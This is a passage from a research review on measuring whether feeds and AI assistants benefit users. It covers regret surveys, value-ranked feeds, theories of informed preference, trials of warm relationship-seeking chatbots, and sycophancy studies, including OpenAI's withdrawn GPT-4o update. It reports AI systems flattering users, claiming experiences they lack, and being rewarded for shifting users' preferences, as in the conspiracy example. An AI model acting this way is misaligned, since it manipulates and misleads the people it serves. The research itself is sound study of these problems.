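*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) combines similar surveys with 34,000 screenshots from people's phones and also links regret to intention. Participants felt most regret when they had picked up the phone without a specific goal. On social media, they regretted reading comment threads and posts chosen by an algorithm more than messaging people or searching for information.

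Participants in Ahmed and colleagues' study reported their original intention after the session, in the same survey as their regret. Someone who feels bad about an evening may conclude that they stayed too long. Asking people for their plan as they open the app, as the Danish experiment did with one group of teenagers, would remove this problem.

Low regret is also a poor sign that time was well spent, because regret correlated only weakly (−0.18) with how meaningful a session felt. Users could feel little regret about short sessions on a feed of pleasant trivia even if they got almost nothing out of them.

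The timing of the question matters too. According to psychological research that Ahmed and colleagues cite, people's short-term regrets are mostly about things they did, and their long-term regrets are mostly about things they failed to do. A survey shown when the app closes can detect a student's annoyance at spending an hour on videos, but not the regret she might feel ten years later that she didn't spend such evenings learning the piano.

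### Questionnaires and sliders

Researchers can ask what a person cares about in life rather than asking about individual sessions. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, both using a psychological theory that sorts human motives into 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure.

In the first study, 141 X users filled in a 57-item questionnaire that measures how a person ranks these values. In the second, 250 users set sliders, one for each value, from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), and watched their feed reorder as they moved them. Some could move only one slider, others up to five, and others all 19.

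A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. The system multiplied each rating by the weight the user gave that value and added up the results. If a user sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3 points. The system then reordered each user's own X feed to put the highest-scoring posts at the top.

The researchers showed each person this feed beside X's own ranking, without labels, and asked which one reflected the chosen values. Random guesses would be right half the time.

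| How the person's values set the ranking | Correct answers | Share who recognized the feed, if the rest guessed |
|---|---|---|
| One top value from the questionnaire | 76.1% | 52% |
| One slider | 72.6% | 45% |
| Two or more sliders | 61.5% | 23% |

The last column is a rough calculation. If 52% of answers come from people who can tell the feeds apart and the other 48% are guesses, half of the guesses will be right, so 76% of all answers will be right. Most people who moved several sliders therefore probably couldn't tell the feed they had designed from the one X gave them. Some values were easier to spot than others. People picked the right feed 90% of the time when the value was caring, but only 47% of the time when it was avoiding upsetting others.

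Slider settings and questionnaire answers agreed only moderately, with an average within-person correlation of 0.39 among the 47 people who could move every slider. Some of the disagreement may be noise, but the two methods also measure different things. Someone may value humility without wanting to read posts about it. The sliders are closer to what people want from a feed, so they are the better guide for ranking one.

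Neither study measured whether people preferred the new feed or felt better off with it. People's ability to recognize their values in the feed shows that the algorithm reflected their answers, but they could still find a value tedious to read about every day.

### Do people hold the ideals they state?

People may tell a researcher that they want documentaries because they would like to be the sort of person who does. If so, a feed built on such statements would suit the person they would like to be rather than the person they are.

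One way to test whether stated preferences can be trusted is to give people what they asked for and see whether they watch it. *Compass* (2026) tested a tool that let people write what they wanted more or less of without leaving the feed. Content that matched their requests took up 58.7% of their watch time, compared with 21.0% for people who had to leave the feed to change their preferences. But the requests were often modest, such as "Beatles History" typed after a related video appeared, so the result is weak evidence about people's loftier ideals.

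Even sincere people may describe their wishes badly. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people describe a feed they would like on Bluesky. An AI then interviewed a randomly chosen group, asking what the feed was for and raising cases they had overlooked, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a humor feed. In this group, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, and 29% preferred the one based on their own description. Another group revised their descriptions with similar written guidance but no interviewer, and their preferences split about evenly between the original and revised feeds, so extra time and instructions don't explain the interview group's gain.

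The interviewer suggested options as well as asking questions, so it may have created some of the wishes it recorded. Deliberation with other people carries the same risk. A fair test would assign people to interviewers that make different suggestions and check whether their feeds diverge.

Researchers can also test whether people will give something up for the ideal they state. People who set a limit that closes the app, or give up money to keep that limit, show that they mean at least part of what they say.

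A person who states an ideal and then ignores it may still hold it. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, with momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and lasting values all present at once. A man might want to check his phone fifty times a day and also want to stop being someone who does that. If every satisfied desire counts equally, his fifty desires to check the phone outweigh his one desire to stop. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* describes theories that avoid this result by counting only desires about one's life as a whole, or by giving priority to desires about one's own desires. Those theories can explain why addiction is bad for an addict who gets every dose he craves. They also imply that a person's answer to a well-phrased question about ideal use is more relevant than any number of clicks.

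### Can hindsight be trusted?

Looking back distorts judgment even when people are honest. According to Kanwal and Tran, people often value an option more after choosing it and the rejected one less, especially if they were unsure at first. Someone who hesitated between a film and a feed may approve of the feed the next morning partly because they chose it. People also persist with a failing course of action because they have already invested in it, and the same tendency could make years on a platform feel more worthwhile than they were.

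Random assignment removes much of the bias in retrospective ratings. If users of two feeds both overrate their evenings by half a point, the difference between the groups is still correct. The comparison goes wrong only when one version of the product distorts hindsight more than the other. This might happen if an assistant keeps telling people they made a wise decision, or if a feed makes them forget how long they stayed.

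### Why should the later self decide?

Even if hindsight were perfectly accurate, we would still need a reason to let it overrule the person who made the choice. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts from the common argument that I should work on my paper tonight because I'll be glad I did. A fourteen-year-old could argue in the same way that she should have a child now because she will love the child and be glad she had it. Her prediction is probably true and her later gladness would be reasonable, but the conclusion seems wrong.

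The reasoning must fail somewhere, because it sometimes supports both options. If the girl waits, she can also expect to be glad she did. Her gladness as a mother would rest on love for a particular child, which she doesn't yet feel when she decides. In a less sympathetic case from Harman, a drug leads a person into terrible choices and makes them happy to have taken it.

An evening on an app is usually more like the unfinished paper. Someone who wakes up tired the next day still wants the same things as when they opened the app, and knows more about how the evening went. A year on a feed may be closer to the young mother's case, since it can change someone's friends, politics and interests, and they may be attached to the new ones by the end. Hindsight is therefore a better guide to whether a single session was good for someone than to whether years on a platform were.

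The opposite mistake is to ignore later judgments altogether. As Shemmer explains in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, the philosopher Derek Parfit thought that reasons a person will have in the future already count today, and that theories which ground reasons in a person's own desires can't explain why. Shemmer partly agrees, holding that future reasons sometimes count today.

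Better information is a stronger claim to authority than a later date. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three kinds of preference that might determine how well off someone is:

- Actual preferences are whatever the person happens to want.
- Informed preferences are those the person can form with accurate information and careful judgment.
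- Ideal preferences are those the person would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought.

Ideal preferences, the ones a person would have if fully informed, are hard to use because nobody has them. Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that tying welfare to such preferences is unworkable. Part of the difficulty is that someone who knew every twist of a thriller would have little reason to watch it. Many philosophers therefore ask what the informed self would want for the actual self, since the informed self could still recommend the thriller. Fumagalli defends informed preferences, which require only as much information as the choice calls for. A person's rating of a chatbot's advice meets this standard better if they give it after trying the advice than if they give it on the spot.

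A well-informed person can still have strange desires. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing welfare utility and quality of life* discusses a man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. He has his facts right and makes no logical error, but it is hard to believe that counting more grass makes him better off. An experimenter who relies on users' own judgment has to accept such cases, since the alternative is to decide for users which pastimes are good for them.

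Contentment can also mislead, because people often adjust their wants to what they can get, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. A woman who has known only feeds ranked by engagement may rate hers highly because she can't picture another kind. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* describes a dilemma for theorists who respond by setting stricter conditions on which desires count. The stricter the conditions, the more easily officials can override what people actually want. The economist Amartya Sen and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein look for a solution in democratic deliberation, where people test their wants against other people's reasons.

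Experiments offer a more direct remedy by letting people try the alternative before they judge. The participants who valued Facebook less after four weeks without it had learned something from the break that discussion could not have taught them.

### Winning approval by changing the user

An experience can inform a person's preferences, but a product can also distort them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this distortion can make most ways of asking for approval unreliable. In the paper's example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some anyway, he comes to believe them and wants more.

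Each showing is worth −100 to the original Bob and +100 to the believer. Suppose the system can act three times and doing nothing is worth zero.

| Whose judgment counts | Never show conspiracy theories | Show them every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 0 | −300 |
| Bob at each moment | 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob at the end | 0 | 300 |

The hindsight rating in the last row is highest for the outcome Bob most wanted to avoid. Converting him also scores higher on moment-by-moment ratings once enough time has passed for the gains to outweigh the initial loss.

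This complicates the case for aiming at long-run use. A longer horizon can reveal the harm clickbait does, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can also make changing the user worthwhile. If a system counts Bob's judgment at each moment, converting him is worthwhile when it plans for three steps but not when it plans for only one.

Relying on Bob's first judgment protects him here, but it would fail him if he had started out as a believer. The system would then reinforce his beliefs and draw him back to them whenever he began to have doubts. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot that respects a client's initial preferences encourages unhealthy thinking that the client would otherwise have come to question.

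One possible standard is how people's tastes would have changed without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using the changes that occurred under random recommendations as the "natural" baseline. A recommender trained to maximize long-run engagement made users' tastes converge, and one that considered only the next click did so to a lesser degree. Penalizing departures from the baseline reduced this effect while still producing engagement. Because the simulated users followed rules taken from earlier work, the experiment shows that an incentive to shift users' tastes can exist, but does not measure how strong it is on a real platform.

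This standard can also discourage helpful influence, such as when a good tutor changes what students want to read. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a rule under which the system may influence a person only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this rule is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, and each one either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

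Kanwal and Tran propose governing how people's preferences develop, so that their values stay coherent and they endorse the changes on reflection. The aim is attractive, but it leaves open whose reflection counts, since Bob would endorse his conversion once he had become a believer. Asking people beforehand which changes they would welcome helps in some cases. It distinguishes a student who signs up for a music course, and so agrees to come out with different tastes, from Bob, who never agreed to be changed.

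In a field experiment, a randomly chosen control group shows how people change without the product, which the simulation could only approximate. Researchers can then have each group judge what the other received. If people who have used a new feed for six months approve of its posts, but people in the control group, shown the same posts, say they would not want them, the feed has probably changed what its users want. To tell whether the change was for the worse, the researchers would need to find out what the users had learned during those six months.

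### Measures that fail in different ways

Two measures are worth combining when a single mistake is unlikely to affect both. An on-the-spot rating and a regret score from the same survey are a weak pair, because a bad mood will lower the rating and raise the regret score. A plan stated before opening the app and a rating given two days later are a much stronger pair, because they tend to go wrong for different reasons. The plan may rest on ignorance of what the session will offer, while the later rating may reflect a change of taste or a wish to justify the choice. If a woman planned to spend twenty minutes, stayed for an hour and wishes two days later that she had kept to the plan, that is good evidence that the extra forty minutes did not serve her.

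Asking people about their ideal use of an app works well alongside giving them a choice with real consequences, such as whether to set a limit that locks them out. People can easily exaggerate their ideal to impress a researcher, but they are less likely to lock themselves out of an app for that reason. They can still misjudge how strict a limit they need, and asking them later whether it was too strict can reveal this. The amount of money people demand to leave a platform is harder to combine with these measures, because a person may demand money to leave a platform that they wish nobody used.

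When people report their feelings during the day, their ideals and hindsight have little room to influence the answers. These reports are therefore a useful check on measures that depend on either, as long as researchers don't treat mood as the whole of welfare. A feed deserves a closer look if people call it worthwhile but feel more anxious every evening after using it, or if it cheers them up but they keep trying to restrict it.

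Value questionnaires are the weakest evidence about whether a product serves someone, because a person's values predict little about which posts they want. They are better for showing whether a feed changes its users' values, if researchers give the same questionnaire to the treatment and control groups before and after the experiment.

A product may win users over by changing them, and the change could affect every answer they give afterward. Researchers therefore can't rule this out with any combination of those answers. They need the users' judgments from before they started using the product and the judgments of people who never used it.

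## Do people benefit over weeks from an AI assistant that seeks a relationship with them?

Users could grow fond of an assistant that acts like a friend even if it does them little good. Researchers can't tell from one conversation whether this happens, so they have asked people to talk to an assistant regularly for several weeks.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of one model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship. A relationship-seeking version jokes, expresses emotions, claims experiences it can't have had, and shares more supposed personal details as the conversations go on.

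### Five versions of one model

The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. As a model like this processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which help determine the next word. The researchers created another list of the same length, called a steering vector, and added a multiple of it to the activations at one middle layer:

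new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, the researchers assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a distant reply to the same prompt. They then trained the vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant reply more likely.

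Setting λ to 1 or 0.5 gives a warm version, 0 gives the ordinary model, and −0.5 or −1 gives a cold version. For example, if one activation is 0.8 and the matching number in the vector is 0.2, the activation becomes 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the five versions.

Written instructions would have been simpler, but a participant can undo them by asking a cold assistant to talk like a close friend. In simulated conversations, such requests shifted models with written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but shifted strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point. The ordinary version also shifted in response to these requests, so the main analysis excludes it and compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. The main results therefore don't show how a warm assistant compares with an ordinary one.

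Ordinary assistants may already be fairly warm. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28.

Steering the assistant to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with the user. Participants who grew fond of a warm version may have been responding partly to the sycophancy.

### Four weeks of conversations

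In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version of the assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A computer also assigned half of them to emotional and personal topics and the other half to debates about UK policy. It gave half of the participants an assistant with a memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who started, 1,820 reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

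Another 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87% of them answered a follow-up survey roughly a month later. Participants in both studies came from the same pool of volunteers but were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons between versions.

The table gives the average for the warm versions minus the average for the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

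| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Found the assistant engaging | +7.4 |
| Found it likeable | +5.4 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Felt understood by it | +10.3 |
| Felt sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relied on it | +2.7 |
| Saw it as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

"Engaging" here is a rating rather than a measure of use, since everyone had the same schedule. The warm versions were more pleasant company but no more useful. Remembering earlier conversations made almost no difference to any of the first three ratings. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot for five days. How close they felt to it and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on whether it had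 information about them.

### How the ratings changed

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people growing used to the cold versions.

Participants rated each conversation on the day they had it, and nobody asked them in the fourth week to reassess their first. The decline in ratings therefore doesn't show that they had been wrong to enjoy the first conversation. The novelty may have worn off, or they may have run out of things to say about the available topics.

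Kirk and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate how much people will keep liking a relationship-seeking assistant. The results support this, but users still rated the relationship-seeking versions higher after four weeks, so the results don't show that a company relying on short tests would pick the version its users rate lower.

The version with λ at 0.5 scored highest for engagingness, attachment, seeming like a friend and making people want AI companionship in future. The warmest version scored lower, although its replies were about as coherent. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. An assistant that reminisces about its childhood may put people off in the same way, but the trial did not test that explanation.

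A company that kept raising warmth until ratings stopped improving would probably end up near the moderate version. Users would avoid the most cloying replies, but they would get the version they became most attached to.

### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may want to gamble more while enjoying it less. If the same happens with an AI assistant, frequent use is weak evidence that people enjoy it.

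Kirk and colleagues measured liking by people's ratings of how likeable and engaging each conversation was. They measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. This sadness grew over the month, and grew faster with warmer versions, while people's enjoyment of those versions fell. People also felt less understood as the weeks went by, especially by the warm versions, though one would expect the opposite in a deepening friendship.

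Sadness grew mainly in the last week, which makes the growth weaker evidence that participants came to want the assistant more. On the first three Fridays they faced a weekend without it, but on the fourth they were losing it for good, so they may have been sadder because the loss was greater. The end of a paid study may also have made them sadder. Neither point explains why users of warm versions were 6 points sadder on average, since everyone had the same schedule and pay.

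The researchers then tested whether people would act on their attachment. They told participants that the servers would be shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the assistant or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the others (66 points against 36). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-session study, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye in that earlier study.

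Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version but also fairly common with the coldest one, so the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative toward it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions. A goodbye may express attachment, politeness or a hope of finally getting a friendly answer, so the behavioral evidence is less clear than the survey answers.

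To look for individuals in whom liking and wanting had separated, Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether each had risen or fallen over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23% who wanted the assistant more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. That label is too strong for most of these people. The method counts only the direction of each change, so someone who enjoyed the assistant slightly less and felt a little sadder on the last day would qualify.

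Comparing the versions is more informative. Giving people a warm version instead of a cold one led to an estimated one extra case for every 23 people, or about 25% against 21%. This difference is borderline significant by the usual two-sided test. The contrast is clearer between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and people who discussed politics with a cold one, at about 27% against 18%.

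### A better mood but no better health

Conversations with the warm versions left people in a slightly better mood (by 2.5 points) than those with the cold ones, but this benefit also shrank over the month and did not lead to better health. Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social ties before and after the trial, and the researchers combined the answers into two scores.

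The estimated difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was about zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations (SD). That rules out a benefit as large as the 0.06 SD improvement from leaving Facebook. For social health, the estimated difference was +0.04 SD and the interval reaches +0.10 SD, so a small benefit remains possible.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. After a month, people who discussed their feelings and personal lives had emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics. But compared with people who had only one session, the first group was no worse off and the politics group was better off, so the gap may reflect a benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from discussing personal topics. It's unclear why discussing politics with a chatbot would improve emotional health. The single-session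 participants were also in a separate study, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Using a warm version for four weeks also made people more likely to expect to seek AI companionship. People who had only a single session showed no such change a month later. The four-week users may have learned that they enjoy such conversations, unlike Bob, who came to want conspiracy theories because a system showed him some. But the health results give them little reason to expect the conversations to make them less lonely or anxious.

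### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a similar trial with OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. A computer assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive, "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

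Participants could stay longer than five minutes, so this trial shows how design affects engagement. People using the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day on ChatGPT, 42% more than people using text, who spent 4.4 minutes.

The researchers report that people using either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people using text for the same amount of time. Adjusting for time weakens the experiment, though, because the voices changed how long people used ChatGPT. Six minutes a day was typical for people using the engaging voice, but only unusually keen people spent that long on the text version. Matching people on time therefore compares different kinds of people, which random assignment was meant to prevent.

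Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, and so did time with other people. Everyone used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without it, and the season could explain both changes. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to use it, so something else in their lives may have led them both to withdraw from others and to talk to ChatGPT.

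The two trials had different results on whether personal conversations increase dependence. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics were a little lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance by 8.6 points compared with politics. The different comparison groups may explain this. People who chose their own topics might use ChatGPT for work every day and come to depend on it for that, while few people need a chatbot to discuss politics.

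In the ChatGPT trial, among people assigned personal topics, preference for talking to humans about personal matters fell by 10.3% and preference for talking to AI about them rose by 11.6% (*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, 2026). *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences can shift much faster. Participants discussed an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who talked to the stranger.

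### Comparisons with people, games and diaries

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell only among those who texted another student, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

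Talking to Sam left students in a less negative mood than writing in the journal. More students also kept talking to Sam after the study than kept writing in the journal, although Sam had not reduced their loneliness any more than the journal had. A company that judged the two activities by return visits would prefer the chatbot, but whether that was the right choice would depend on whether students wanted a better mood or less loneliness. The students who texted each other were the most likely to continue, so in their case continued use and benefit went together.

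*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) objects that these students had first met briefly in person, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. It also cites experiments in which AI companions relieved loneliness for up to a week, and did so better than YouTube or a journal. Those results and the Canadian ones could both be right if the relief doesn't last.

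*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared 21 days of chatting with Replika, a companion app, with 21 days of word games. It found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Only 155 people finished, so the trial would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.45 SD. After one and two weeks, the Replika users said more often than the word-game players that they wanted company or someone to talk to, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

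The clearest benefits come from an app whose aim is not to form a relationship with the user. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, studied 486 American students for six weeks, giving some an app called Flourish and putting the others on a waiting list. The app's chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a gratitude diary or complimenting a friend. By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list (0.33 SD), and their loneliness had fallen slightly faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably.

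Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and another holds shares in it. The students on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, which could produce demand effects, and several of the results are only just statistically significant. Still, a chatbot plausibly helps people more when it encourages them to turn to their friends than when it acts as a friend itself. To test this, researchers would need to give some students the same chatbot without the suggestions to turn to friends.

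### What surveys of users add

Surveys can follow people who chose an AI companion, and for longer than any of these trials, but their results are correlations. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The researchers suspect that chatbots displace human company. But they measured all three in the same survey, so people who had already lost touch with friends may have turned to chatbots.

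By contrast, a study of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, suggests a benefit. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, report that 1,284 users' satisfaction with life rose from 5.0 to 5.5 out of 10 over four weeks. The study had no control group, and people often look for help at a low point and then recover anyway. The analysis also includes only people who answered again at four weeks, who may be the ones Ash suited.

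People who used Ash on more days improved more, but people who spent more time on ChatGPT in the trial by Fang and colleagues ended up lonelier. Neither study randomly assigned how much people used the product, so neither can show whether heavy use helps or harms them.

### Would people respond the same way outside a trial?

Kirk and colleagues assigned people to an assistant they might never have chosen. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Whether people want to talk to an AI seems to affect how they rate it. In five-minute experiments by Shi and colleagues, people rated the AI above a human stranger only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. Trials that assign people a companion average over the general population, so they may understate how much willing users enjoy it and miss harm to the few who become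 deeply attached.

People also likely use a warm assistant more, an effect that can't be seen when the schedule is fixed. Two hours a day might cut into time with friends in a way that ten minutes would not. When Zhao and colleagues had people stop using AI assistants for two weeks, their loneliness fell, though most of them had used ChatGPT mainly for work.

Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, which helped keep 91% of them in the study to the end. In ordinary use, people who tire of an assistant stop using it, so the ratings of those who remain fall less. The study therefore measures the change in the average person's enjoyment more accurately than a company's own data would, but the company would see a smaller decline.

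Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024 and was much smaller than the best models even at the time of the trial. Newer assistants give better advice, which might make long personal conversations more useful, but they may also be better at winning users' affection. Shi and colleagues ran their experiment once with GPT-4o and again with the much newer Claude Opus 4.6. In the two runs combined, talking to the AI made people more likely to choose an AI, which is some evidence that the shift in preferences does not depend on an old model.

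A month is long enough for the novelty to fade, but perhaps not for friendships to weaken or for someone to learn to handle a problem better. The main trial also took its last measurements on the final day of use, so we don't know whether people who felt sad that day had forgotten the assistant a week later or looked for another one.

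## What happens when AI assistants are tuned to users' immediate ratings?

Kirk and colleagues set how warm each of their assistants was. A company that trains on users' ratings will instead get whatever mix of warmth, agreement and candor its users reward. People usually rate a reply before acting on it, so they may rate it highly because it was pleasant to read, whether or not it helped.

### How ratings steer an assistant

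Companies collect ratings in two main forms. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down judges one reply or conversation. In a pairwise choice, a user or paid rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. A reward model trained to predict such choices is called a preference model, and a standard formula turns its scores into probabilities:

chance of choosing reply A over reply B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

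Suppose two replies contain the same advice, but one also praises the user. If people choose the reply with praise 55% of the time, the preference model learns to score it 0.2 points higher. If nothing else in the reward penalizes praise, the trained assistant can end up praising almost everyone, even though people chose the plainer reply 45% of the time.

Companies also use ratings in the A/B tests they run before releasing a new version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use in these tests. Such a test is a poor check on training that relied on the same kind of rating, because if users reward flattery, a flattering version will do well in both.

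### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

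OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

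Most of the evidence before the launch favored the update. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dispelled their doubts. It launched the update because of the positive response from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call."

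In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In its second explanation, the company promised to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B test results looked good.

OpenAI published no figures, and it had changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal. To find out, it would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the signal and one without. The case is stronger evidence about release tests, because an A/B test favored a version that the company withdrew within days. User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem after the launch, so the ratings had some use. But OpenAI had relied on them to assess sycophancy, which its A/B test was not designed to measure.

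### Advice after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, on how flattery affects people who ask for advice.

In the first, 804 people imagined they had written one of four posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had defended them. Participants read either GPT-4o's defense or a version the researchers had rewritten to match the members' verdict.

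In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one AI to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

The table shows how people with the sycophantic AI differed from the other group. Percentages are relative to the other group's average, and point differences are on seven-point scales.

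| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Thought they had behaved rightly | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willing to apologize or make amends | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rated the AI's replies as good | +9% | +9% |
| Would use the AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |
| Trusted the AI to be capable and reliable | +6% | +8% |

A company that compared the two AIs by rated quality or by users' willingness to return would have chosen the sycophantic one on either measure. Participants called the two AIs objective or fair at about the same rate, so many apparently did not recognize the flattery.

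It is less clear whether the sycophantic AI left people worse off. Neither experiment had a neutral AI, so part of each difference may come from the critical AI persuading people that they were at fault. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live experiment, and someone who has done nothing wrong may be right not to apologize. The results show that people rate sycophantic advice highly and that it changes what they intend to do, but nobody asked participants a month later whether they had made up with the other person or were glad of the advice.

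Ordinary assistants often take the user's side as well. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 forum posts whose writers had been judged by other users to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong 51% of the time. The test included no posts whose writers had been judged to be in the right, so this figure alone doesn't distinguish flattery from poor judgment.

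### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added the missing neutral comparison. The neutral AI wrote a reply without instructions to take a side, and a second step removed any affirming language. All the experiments used the same underlying model, a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

In one of the shorter experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. Those who used the sycophantic AI reported more emotional support (0.54 SD) and more recognition of their strengths (0.73 SD). They did not report significantly more practical advice or new perspectives (0.07 SD).

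The longest experiment lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people. A computer assigned them to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, an AI that challenged their views, or no AI at all. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which the AI's agreement could do harm, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

Compared with people who used the neutral AI, those who used the sycophantic one found their conversations more helpful, felt better afterward and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. In the trial of relationship-seeking models, the feeling of being understood faded, and neither trial explains why.

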